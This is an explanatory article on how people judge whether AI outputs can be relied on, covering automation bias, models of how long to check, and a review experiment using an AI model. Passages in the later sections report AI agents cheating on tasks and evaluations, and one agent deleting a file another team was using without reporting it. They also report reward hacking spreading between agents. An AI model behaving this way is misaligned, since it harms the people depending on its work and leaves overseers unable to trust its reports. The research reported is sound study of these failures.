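# Cognitive verification: how people judge whether an AI output can be relied on in high-stakes work

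## What cognitive verification is and how human factors research describes it

Cognitive verification is a person's judgment of whether a particular AI output is correct, applicable to the case and safe to act on. A radiologist does it when software suggests a category for a mammogram, as does a lawyer reading a brief drafted by a language model or a caseworker considering a risk score. The reviewer is whoever judges the output before anyone uses it, and laws on human oversight tend to assume that this person is able to judge it. Much of what researchers know about cognitive verification comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. Its central ideas are much older than today's AI systems.

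### One recommendation for one patient

Suppose a hospital uses a system that recommends doses of a blood thinner. In tests on past patients, it gave the right recommendation 98% of the time. It now recommends the standard dose for an 81-year-old woman, and a doctor has to decide whether to sign the order.

The 98% is useful to the doctor because it means the recommendation is probably right. But it is an average over many patients. About 20 in every 1,000 recommendations will be wrong, and the doctor can't tell from the test result whether this is one of them. The average can also hide large differences between groups of patients. Suppose 95% of the test patients had healthy kidneys and the system was right for 99% of them, while the other 5% had kidney disease and the system was right for 79%. Overall accuracy is then 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.79 = 0.98, but if the woman has kidney disease,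 the chance of a wrong recommendation is about one in five.

Before the doctor sees such a system, engineers verify and validate it. In system verification, they check whether the system as a whole meets its specification, such as a score of 98% on a given set of cases. In validation, they check whether it suits its intended use. A system can meet its specification and still be unsuitable, for instance because the test cases came from a hospital with younger patients. The doctor may want to know the results of both, but they can't establish whether the system is right about this woman, because any system, good or poor, can be right or wrong about a single patient.

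"Cognitive verification" is a descriptive label with no settled definition in the literature. Researchers instead write about appropriate reliance, trust calibration, automation bias, complacency or verification intensity. Most of these terms describe success or failure rather than the act of checking. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) collected labels for what goes wrong, including "over-reliance" and "automation dependence", while the systematic review by Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) covers terms for what goes right, such as warranted trust and justified trust. Verification intensity is the closest to the activity itself. Kupfer and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, measured it by the time people spent on an AI hiring dashboard, their clicks and the pages they visited. Writers also use the word "verification" differently. Rochia (2026), in *Don't Trust. Verify*, a commentary by a former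 compliance officer, calls judging an output "review" and reserves "verification" for examining the inputs, assumptions and process behind it. A doctor checking an AI output needs some of each, as far as the inputs can be inspected.

The doctor judges the recommendation's meaning, assumptions and consequences. To judge its meaning, the doctor checks which drug and dose it recommends, for which diagnosis, and whether what it says is true, including whether the record contains that diagnosis. The assumptions are whatever must hold for the recommendation to fit this patient, for example that the kidney test on file is recent and that she takes nothing else that thins the blood. If her kidneys have got worse since that test, a dose can match the guideline exactly and still be wrong. The consequences are what follows from acting on the recommendation. Too high a dose may cause bleeding, too low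 a dose may allow a stroke, and either mistake could go unnoticed for days.

It is harder to judge whether an AI output leaves out relevant information than to judge anything it includes. If an AI summary of a patient's record does not mention last month's stomach bleed, every sentence in it can be true, leaving the doctor nothing to disagree with.

How often reviewers agree with the system doesn't measure how well they tell right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose the doctor's department reviews 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. The reviewers object to 12 of the wrong ones and 49 of the 980 right ones. Their catch rate, the share of wrong outputs they object to, is 60%. Their false-alarm rate, the share of right outputs they object to, is 5%. The other eight wrong recommendations are escaped errors, which pass review and reach patients. If every objection leads to an override, a decision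 to depart from the AI's output, the department makes 61 overrides, and in 49 of them the system was right. A department that signed everything would let 20 errors through and make no overrides. Whether the reviewing does any good therefore depends on what the doctors do after objecting and how much harm each kind of mistake does. In ordinary work nobody knows which 20 are wrong, so one way to estimate these rates is to plant seeded errors, which are known mistakes inserted to test whether reviewers find them.

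### From the control room to automation bias

Human factors researchers first encountered the reviewer's problem in industrial plants and cockpits. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how designers who regard the operators of a process plant as unreliable automate what they can, and leave the operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. The operators must also watch the automatic system and step in when it fails.

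Bainbridge argued that this arrangement weakens the abilities it depends on. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may have become an inexperienced one, yet will have to take over when something unusual is wrong with the plant. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, because recall depends on how often a person uses it. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant's state, and manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to build one. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

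Monitoring an automated system is difficult. Bainbridge pointed to vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an alert operator has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". A company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure that it does the job well. The operator cannot follow the computer's calculations in real time and can only judge whether its decisions look "acceptable". If human judgment was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it would be good enough to choose which ones to accept.

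The paper is an argument with few measurements, and parts of it depend on how little time the operator has. A plant operator may have seconds, while the doctor usually has minutes. People can also sometimes check an answer they couldn't have produced. A junior clerk, for example, can confirm that a court case exists without being able to write the brief that cites it. But the objection holds where checking a conclusion means redoing the reasoning. Bainbridge's answer was that the computer should then make decisions using methods and criteria the operator can understand, and at a pace the operator can follow, even if that is less efficient. Checking also adds work, and Bainbridge reported a 1980 study in which performance got worse with computer aid because the operator made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer too.

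In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the field the terms misuse, for relying on automation too much, and disuse, for neglecting it where it would help. Their third term, abuse, describes designers and managers automating a function without regard for the people left with the rest of the work, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product. A review step added to a finished AI product, with no time set aside for it and no access to the evidence, would fit that description.

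False alarms commonly lead to disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley traced many of them to neglect of the base rate, which is how common the condition is. Suppose a disease affects one patient in 100, and a warning system is right for 98% of sick patients and 98% of healthy ones. Among 10,000 patients, it will correctly flag 98 of the 100 who are sick and wrongly flag 198 of the 9,900 who are healthy, so about two thirds of its warnings will be false. A doctor who learns to dismiss the warnings will be right most of the time but will also dismiss some of the 98 correct ones.

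Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues gave the name "automation bias" to a form of misuse they found in research on aviation. They defined it as using "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a definition that *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a 2024 study of hiring, quotes in full. Skitka's group argued that an automated cue makes people less likely to look for other information or to work through what they already have. *Black Box Warning* applies this argument to language models in infectious disease medicine.

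Two kinds of error follow, and both can occur with prescribing software. An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the automation did not flag it. For example, a doctor orders amoxicillin for a patient whose penicillin allergy appears only in a nurse's note. The software checks the allergy field, which is empty, and gives no warning, so the doctor assumes the drug is safe. A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong, as when the software warns of an interaction that poses no danger at this dose and the doctor withdraws a drug the patient needs. Pilots make the same errors when they miss a failing engine because no warning light came on, or shut down a healthy engine because one did. In each case, other evidence was available. Omission errors differ from missing content, which is a defect in the output itself, though a summary with missing content can lead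 its readers to make omission errors.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, explained misuse and disuse as a mismatch between people's trust and what the machine can do. In their example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. In their example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour that depends on trust and on other factors, such as workload, self-confidence and whether there is time to use the system. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong.

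Lee and See divided the match between trust and capability into calibration, resolution and specificity. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. It has good resolution when a large change in capability produces a similarly large change in trust. It has functional specificity when it applies to particular functions rather than the whole system, and temporal specificity when it changes with the situation. Calibration alone is not enough, as the blood thinner example shows. A doctor who trusts the system at 98% for every patient is perfectly calibrated on average but has no functional specificity, and will miss errors that mostly affect patients with kidney disease, far out of proportion to their share of the ward.

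Lee and See say that trust guides people when automation is too complex to understand fully, so a doctor who opens the lab results needs to rely less on trust. People who are inclined to trust automation can still be good at checking it. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency detected 53.4% of automation failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. They call the result unexpected, and it is a reason not to choose reviewers by how sceptical they sound.

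Before 2010, researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately, treating complacency as a failing of people who monitor an automated system and automation bias as a failing of people who use one to make decisions. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) analysed the two sets of studies together and proposed attention as the common cause. Complacency appeared when manual tasks competed with the automated task for the operator's attention. In their model, a similar loss of attention contributes to automation bias, because the person gives the available evidence against the automated cue too little attention for it to affect the decision.

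### How hard the output is to check

Many in human factors believed that automation bias occurs only when people do several things at once, which would make a reviewer with a single document and a quiet room fairly safe. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, checked this belief against studies published between 1983 and 2015. They found 890 papers and kept 40, only six of them from health care. They included only studies whose participants could do the task by hand and could verify whether the automation was correct, so participants had the means to avoid the errors. Lyell and Coiera then rated each task for verification complexity, meaning how much information and reasoning it takes to establish whether an output is correct.

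Lyell and Coiera also found automation bias in single tasks, typically diagnosis rather than monitoring, where verification complexity was high. A warning that a dose exceeds the maximum has low verification complexity, because the doctor only compares two numbers. Complexity is high for a recommendation to stop treatment, because the doctor has to consider the patient's history, test results and other illnesses together with the guideline. Lyell and Coiera attribute the bias to cognitive load, which can be raised by a second task or by the difficulty of a single one. This finding is more worrying for reviewers of AI output, because removing their other tasks does not make a hard judgment easy.

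The evidence for this idea is moderately good at best. Studies reported the bias in very different ways, and few tested whether it was statistically significant against a control condition. Other differences between diagnosis and monitoring could also explain an association across studies. When *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested the idea experimentally, participants made both omission and commission errors, but task complexity made no difference. Task complexity is related to verification complexity but not identical to it.

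The usual reference for the size of the effect is an earlier systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), which covered 74 studies from health care, aviation and other fields. In a meta-analysis, they found that wrong advice from clinical decision support raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so clinicians who would make 20 wrong decisions in 100 on their own would make about 25 when given wrong advice. Goddard and colleagues also listed factors that seemed to strengthen the bias, including workload, time pressure and a disposition to trust, and factors that seemed to protect against it, including experience, confidence in one's own judgment and accountability for the outcome.

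Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, revisited that list using 35 experimental studies from 2015 to 2025 with 19,774 participants. Professional experience was still the best protection, but it was incomplete. In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with category suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On the cases with wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Less experienced readers made more commission errors, but omission errors were about as common in every group. Twelve errors in 40 is a far higher rate than the 2% in the hospital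 example, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to bad advice than of how much harm to expect on a ward.

Confidence was a less reliable guide than Goddard and colleagues had described. In a study of 30 physicians reading electrocardiograms, confidence predicted accuracy only among the cardiology fellows; the others could feel sure and still follow a wrong automated diagnosis. In a study of 319 people playing a financial game, trust in the particular situation was associated with following advice more, while a general propensity to trust was associated with following it less. In dermatology, trust explained at most 24.1% of the variation in reliance. People's stated opinions of AI can also differ from how they use it. Radiologists in one experiment rated advice lower when it carried an AI label but relied on it anyway.

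People who know more about AI do not always judge better when to rely on it. In a study of 9,000 people identifying aircraft, those with the least background in AI tended to avoid its advice, those with a moderate amount relied on it too much, and those with the most came closest to appropriate reliance. Romeo and Conti think the middle group knew enough to overrate their own understanding. If that is right, a short introductory course could leave reviewers worse off than no course, though the study compared people who already differed in background and did not test a course.

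Later evidence weakened the case for accountability as a remedy, which Lyell and Coiera had already doubted. Among the 93 participants in the hiring study by Kupfer and colleagues, stressing responsibility for the decision had no significant effect on how intensively people checked. Telling them that the system makes errors did have a significant effect, according to Romeo and Conti. But in the first task, warned participants spent more time than the control group on one set of detail pages (an average of 74 seconds against 48) and less on the level above (121 against 234). They seem to have shifted their effort rather than simply added to it, though individuals varied so widely that the averages deserve caution.

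The largest challenge comes from three studies in Romeo and Conti's set that found no automation bias. In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiments on whether to renew teachers' contracts, participants followed a low algorithmic score more readily when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name. Studies of 124 police officers and of mental health professionals likewise found that people accepted recommendations that agreed with their own judgment and resisted those that did not. On this view, people are showing confirmation bias, and the machine's authority has little influence. Romeo and Conti reply that confirmation bias cannot explain the radiologists who followed advice they rated poorly. Both mechanisms probably operate, in different people or on different cases. The distinction matters in practice because evidence of a system's past errors may correct a reviewer who trusts the machine too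 much but will do little for one who accepts an answer because they already agree with it.

Romeo and Conti did not pool their results into a single estimate, they left out conference papers and preprints, and they acknowledge that their database search missed relevant studies. The studies they reviewed covered recommendations, scores, alerts and classifications, and none tested people checking pages of text from a language model. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomized study in which physicians who used a language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses when the model was wrong. This shows that the bias occurs with language models, but not whether it is stronger than with alerts or scores. It may be stronger because fluent, assured prose conveys more confidence than the content deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?*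 describes this explanation as plausible but reports finding no study that had tested it directly.

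## Deciding which outputs to check and how thoroughly

Nobody can check every AI output as thoroughly as possible, because that would often take longer than doing the work by hand. But anything a reviewer leaves unchecked may contain an error that somebody has to deal with later, when it is usually harder to fix.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) illustrates the trade-off between speed and checking with two analysts who get the same AI draft of a one-page brief, which takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One analyst compares the draft with the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst is done 28 minutes sooner but leaves both errors in the brief. Whether that is a saving overall depends on how much trouble the errors cause whoever finds them.

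### A model of checking time

To work out how much checking is worthwhile, Lijo borrows a formula from search theory, which analysts in the US Navy developed in the 1940s. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability q. If the error is there, a reviewer who looks for V minutes finds it with probability

1 − e^(−V/k)

where k is the average time it takes to find an error. This probability is the reviewer's catch rate, and k will be larger for outputs with high verification complexity. With k = 5, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen, so the early minutes achieve the most.

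An error the reviewer finds costs R minutes to repair. An escaped error costs c minutes, often of somebody else's time. The expected total cost of a draft, in minutes, is the sum of checking, repairs and escaped errors:

V + qR(1 − e^(−V/k)) + qc × e^(−V/k)

A reviewer should stop checking once the next minute is expected to save no more than a minute. After V minutes, the chance that the draft contains an error the reviewer hasn't found is q × e^(−V/k). If there is one, the next minute has about a 1/k chance of revealing it, and finding it saves c − R minutes. The next minute therefore saves about q(c − R)/k × e^(−V/k) minutes on average.

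Sometimes even the first minute isn't worth a minute. With V at zero, the value of the next minute is q(c − R)/k, so checking pays only when the error rate q is above k/(c − R). Above that threshold, the best checking time is

V = k × ln(q(c − R)/k)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Lijo uses k = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, for an error that takes ten hours to undo. The threshold is then 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 5% of drafts contain an error, checking initially saves 5.9 minutes for each minute spent, and the best checking time is 5 × ln(5.9), or about 8.9 minutes. After that much checking, 0.85% of drafts still contain an undetected error. The average draft takes 8.9 minutes of checking, 0.4 of repairs and 5.1 of undoing missed errors, or 14.4 in all. Without any checking, undoing errors would take an average of 30 minutes per draft (5% of 600).

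| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Drafts with an escaped error | Total cost per draft | Cost if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 min | 0.85% | 22.8 min | 120 min |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 18.3 min | 60 min |
| 5% | 8.9 min | 0.85% | 14.4 min | 30 min |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% | 5.9 min | 6 min |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | 3 min | 3 min |

When the AI's error rate is above the threshold, the escaped-errors column surprisingly stays at 0.85% however good or bad the AI is, because the reviewer always stops when the chance of a remaining error has fallen to 0.85%. A firm that switched to a better AI would save time, because the reviewer would reach that point sooner, but its rate of escaped errors would not fall unless the new AI's error rate was below the threshold.

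Making outputs easier to check lowers both the total cost and the rate of escaped errors. If the AI's error rate falls fivefold, from 5% to 1%, the total cost drops to 5.9 minutes but the rate of escaped errors stays the same. If k falls fivefold instead, from five minutes to one, perhaps because each figure now links to its source, the total cost drops to 4.9 minutes and the rate of escaped errors drops to 0.17%.

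Progress in AI doesn't automatically lower k. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Position*, a paper on coding agents, that the agents usually succeed but their code changes are consistently longer than the reference solutions. Longer changes take longer to review. Wang and colleagues also warn against relying on automated tests that the AI wrote together with the code, because such tests are not independent evidence and the reviewer also has to check whether they test for the right thing.

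### Trusting the AI too much or too little

Reviewers rarely know q, so they have to act on what they believe it is. Suppose q is 5% but the analyst believes it is 0.5%. That is below the threshold, so the analyst checks nothing. This saves 9.3 minutes of checking, but escaped errors add 24.9 minutes, for a net loss of 15.6 minutes per draft. If the analyst is wrong by the same factor in the other direction and believes q is 50%, the analyst checks for 20.4 minutes and almost no errors escape. The net loss is then only 7.0 minutes.

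Over-trust leads to a larger loss than under-trust because dividing the believed error rate by ten removes a fixed number of minutes of checking but multiplies escaped errors by ten. Lijo shows that a reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m loses k(m − 1 − ln m) minutes, as long as the believed rate is still above the threshold. When the true rate is high enough for this formula to apply, the reviewer in the example loses 33.5 minutes per draft from tenfold over-trust and still loses 7.0 from tenfold under-trust. The difference hardly matters for smaller misjudgments. A reviewer who believes the rate is half its true value loses 1.5 minutes, and one who believes it is double loses 1.0.

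Reviewers who are unsure of the error rate have a reason to lean towards the higher figure. An analyst who thinks the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 10% should check as if it were 5.5%, the average of the two. Treating 1% as the normal rate and 10% as a remote possibility would be a mistake, because most of the expected errors come from the 10% case.

People sometimes work faster but less accurately with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 did it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% were right. From these figures, Lijo calculates that using the AI was worthwhile only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes of a consultant's time. The results are consistent with over-trust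 but don't establish it, because a consultant who knew exactly how unreliable GPT-4 was might also have checked little if a wrong answer in the experiment had few consequences.

### When the reviewer doesn't bear the cost

The best amount of checking also depends on whose losses count. Suppose the firm loses 600 minutes to each escaped error, but the analyst personally bears only 60 of them. The analyst's threshold for checking is then an error rate of 5/50, or 10%, rather than 0.85%. At an error rate of 5%, the analyst does best by checking nothing, although the firm would be better off with 8.9 minutes of checking.

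*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses this conflict in a model that also covers whether to use the AI at all. In its illustration, the worker gets a task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 8 units to the worker and 14 to the institution, while failure loses them 6 and 12. For a worker whose effort in doing the task by hand counts as 4 units, working by hand yields 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 4 = 0.5, while passing on the AI's answer unchecked yields 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1. A worker who is poor at checking will therefore pass the answer on unchecked, and the institution's benefit, which subtracts 30% of the worker's effort, falls from 6.3 to 4.9. With a worker who is much better at checking, the institution's benefit can instead rise to about 9, because that worker delegates the task and finds many of the errors.

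The worker in this example has no automation bias and knows exactly how often the AI fails, so telling them more about its errors would change nothing. Huang and colleagues also find that behaviour can change abruptly. In their model, a worker gains most by delegating everything or nothing, so a slight improvement in the AI can move someone from doing all the work by hand to doing none of it. These are theorems about rational workers, and real workers may change more gradually. Still, an employer who wants thorough checking should look at whether reviewers have time for it and what happens to them when they miss an error. The hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues suggests that reminding reviewers of their responsibility may not be enough.

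### Errors that more time won't find

In Lijo's model, a reviewer who looks long enough always finds the error. That is plausible for a wrong figure in a table when the source is at hand, but less so for missing content or a legal argument whose flaw only a specialist would recognise. A reviewer can spend an hour on such an output and be no closer to finding the problem.

To illustrate with figures that don't come from Lijo's paper, suppose this reviewer can find only 60% of errors, however long they look. The chance of finding an error in V minutes becomes 0.6 × (1 − e^(−V/k)), and the other values stay the same. The threshold rises from 0.85% to 1.4%. At an error rate of 5%, the best checking time falls from 8.9 minutes to 5 × ln(0.6 × 5.9), or about 6.3, because each minute of checking now finds fewer errors. Errors escape in about 2.85% of drafts, made up of 2% with errors the reviewer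 could never have found and 0.85% with errors that weren't worth a longer search. The total cost rises from 14.4 minutes to 23.6.

When the reviewer can find at most 60% of errors, a better AI does improve quality. Halving its error rate to 2.5% cuts escaped errors from 2.85% to 1.85%, because there are fewer errors the reviewer can't find. So Lijo's result that a better AI saves time without improving quality depends on a reviewer who could find every error. Giving a reviewer with the 60% limit more time would do little to reduce escaped errors. A second reviewer with different knowledge, or access to a record the first one couldn't see, could raise that limit.

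Lijo tested the model under other assumptions. The formula for the best checking time fails if errors become steadily harder or easier to find as the search goes on. But over-trust still led to faster and worse work in 11 of 12 comparisons, and in the twelfth it was no slower and no better. The model also assumes that reviewers never flag correct outputs as wrong. In the hospital department described earlier, most objections were to correct recommendations, and a reviewer who changes a correct recommendation wastes time and may introduce an error. Where such false alarms are common, the real threshold for checking is higher than the formula gives.

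### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions in an experiment on AI reviewers, so the results are not direct evidence about people. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked AI-drafted briefs containing nine financial figures, three for each of three companies. Each draft had either no error or one seeded error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter or one with two digits swapped. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its instructions were to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine lines therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile when more than 4.5% of drafts (27/600) contained an error.

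When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, as the model predicts. But in 96% of reviews it looked up either none of the nine lines or all of them, so its effort didn't rise gradually. At an error rate of 2%, three quarters of reviews involved no lookups. At 5%, 54% covered every line, and from 10% upwards every review did. Partial checking would have had some value, since reviewers limited to a single lookup caught 32% of the errors and those limited to three caught 48%. Nine lookups covered every line and caught every error, so the low, steady rate of missed errors in the model didn't appear.

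Lijo then tested over-trust by telling the reviewer that 3% of drafts were wrong when 30% were. In 29 of 40 reviews it looked up nothing. A wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate. Under the time values set in the instructions, over-trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified didn't solve the problem. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

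The reviewer corrected the wrong figure whenever it opened a line that exposed the error, so all of the harm came from lines it left unopened. People can miss an error even with the evidence open, so the loss from over-trust could be larger for them. The experiment also tested only one AI model, and the model's instructions stated the costs, which a human reviewer has to guess.

### Where the error rate comes from

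An error rate is useful to a reviewer only if it comes from similar work. The blood thinner system was wrong for 2% of patients overall, but for 1% of those with healthy kidneys and 21% of those with kidney disease. The values from Lijo's example are enough to show the effect, although a serious bleed is far worse than losing ten hours of someone's time. With those values, a doctor who applies the 2% to everyone should spend 4.3 minutes on each recommendation. A doctor who knows both rates should spend 0.8 minutes on a patient with healthy kidneys and 16 on one with kidney disease. Only one patient in 20 has kidney disease, so the second doctor averages 1.6 minutes per patient, well under half the first doctor's time, and lets through the same overall share of errors.

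Rates also differ greatly between AI systems. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which Gray Swan ran on 20 models in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Across all scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (东方财富网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, also gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash.

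q includes honest mistakes as well as cheating, so a cheating rate alone doesn't give q. But cheating rates differ so much between models that no single figure can describe how often "AI" is wrong. If cheating were the only way to fail, the best checking time with the values in Lijo's example would be zero for GPT-6.2 Astra and 21.5 minutes for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A firm that moved from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Neon would need a new estimate, although both come from the same developer. The estimate for a single model is also imprecise. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. In the example, the best checking time is 1.7 minutes at the lower limit and 11.1 minutes at the upper limit.

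A model's reliability depends on the task. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated more than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but 东方财富网 reports that two of them did best in Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in ordinary-looking content. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. On a set of cybersecurity tasks, five models each cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of 475 runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI points out that a model that cheats can appear to have completed a difficult task. Cheating therefore raises k as well as q, because a reviewer needs longer to find the problem when the work looks finished.

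The same model can behave differently on the same kind of task in a different setting. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents working alongside others. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If a firm measures the error rate of one agent and then deploys a team of them, that rate may not apply to the team.

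Users seem to notice when an AI suits their circumstances badly. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Of those who had problems with unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they verified outputs, compared with 80.8% of the others. These figures are self-reported and can't show whether users checked the answers that needed checking.

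The best source for q is therefore a count of errors in the organisation's own past outputs from the same system and the same kind of task. The count has to restart after a major change to either. It can also show that checking isn't needed. In Lijo's experiment, the AI drafted 140 briefs without making any errors of its own, which puts its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence. That is below the 4.5% at which a full check was worthwhile. A reviewer without access to this record checked every line of 20 drafts and corrected nothing. But lower thresholds require longer records, and it takes 352 error-free drafts in a row to show that a rate is below 0.85%.

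### Sorting outputs in practice

Few reviewers will calculate a logarithm before reading a document, but they can rank outputs by the value of the first minute of checking, q(c − R)/k. The table ranks five outputs this way, using invented figures and a repair time of ten minutes for each.

| Output | Error rate | Time to find an error (k) | Cost of an escaped error | Value of the first minute | Best checking time |
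|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes of an internal meeting | 10% | 5 min | 30 min | 0.4 min | none |
| Website change that is easy to undo | 20% | 20 min | 1 hour | 0.5 min | none |
| Long analysis without sources | 5% | 60 min | 10 hours | 0.5 min | none |
| Figures in a client brief | 5% | 5 min | 10 hours | 5.9 min | 9 min |
| Script that permanently deletes records | 20% | 20 min | 100 hours | 59.9 min | 82 min |

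Stakes and reversibility come first, because c varies far more than the other quantities. The script needs over an hour of checking and the website change needs none, even though they have the same error rate and are equally hard to check. Reversing an action is sometimes easier than reviewing it. If the script moved the records to an archive for 30 days, a mistake would do much less harm, and the reviewer could use most of that hour for other work. The archive helps only if somebody would notice the mistake within 30 days.

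Serious incidents appear to be a small share of AI failures, but they can account for most of the harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports by users whose AI agents misbehaved. An AI classifier rated 79% of the incidents as harmless or recoverable and 3.4% as irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified these reports, and people may be more likely to post about dramatic failures. If users lost 100 hours to each of the irreversible or critical incidents and an average of one hour to each of the others, the 3.4% would make up more than three quarters of the time lost, and a reviewer who planned for the typical incident would miss most of the harm.

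When an error could kill someone or cause them to lose their freedom, the threshold is too low to be useful. If the harm from an error is valued at 1,000 hours and k is five minutes, the threshold is about one error in 12,000 outputs. Showing that a system is that reliable would take about 36,000 error-free outputs, and few organisations will ever have that many from one version of one system on one kind of task. In practice, reviewers should check every such output, whatever the system's benchmark score.

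Ease of checking matters most for outputs like the long analysis. Its errors are as frequent as those in the client brief and waste as much time, but they take so long to find that checking uses more time than it saves. The analysis still isn't safe to send out unchecked, because escaped errors would waste an average of 30 minutes. The reviewer can ask for a version with a source for every claim, which might bring k down to the level of the brief, or do the work without the AI.

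When there isn't time to check everything, reviewers should spend each minute where it is worth most. A reviewer with half an hour for both the brief and the script should spend all of it on the script, and check the brief later if it can wait. Even the thirtieth minute on the script is worth about 13 minutes, compared with 5.9 for the first minute on the brief.

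## Forming an independent view before reading the AI's answer

A reviewer who has decided to check an output still has to choose when to read it. The doctor with the blood thinner recommendation could study the patient's record and settle on a dose before opening the system's answer. The doctor could also look at the record and the answer side by side, or read the answer first and then check it against the record.

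The order matters because of anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first number or answer they see. Reading the AI's answer first is usually quickest and lets the reviewer benefit fully from correct advice, but it also gives wrong advice more influence. Most software shows the evidence and the answer together. The reviewer can begin with either, but many will probably start with the answer because it is shorter and easier to read. Deciding before seeing the answer protects best against anchoring, but it takes longer, and a reviewer who has committed to an answer may refuse a better one. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, argues that the same advice can help a clinician deliberate or can close off alternatives too early, depending partly on when it appears.

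Reviewers can't always form their own view before seeing the AI's answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a voice-based assistant that made suggestions while physicians were still gathering information and had not yet formed a view.

### What an independent answer is worth

Suppose a doctor working alone answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient needs a reduced dose, and gets 80% right. The AI gets 90% right, and its mistakes are unrelated to the doctor's. In 100 cases, both will be right in 72 and both wrong in two. They will disagree in the other 26, with the AI right in 18 and the doctor in eight. When the two agree, they are right 97% of the time. The doctor can therefore accept the shared answer quickly in those 74 cases and spend the time on the 26 disagreements, which contain eight of the AI's ten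 errors.

A doctor's agreement is much weaker evidence that the AI is right if the doctor has already seen its answer, though to the doctor it will still feel as if two independent opinions had agreed. If anchoring makes the doctor accept half of the wrong answers they would otherwise have disputed, six of the ten errors will go unnoticed instead of two.

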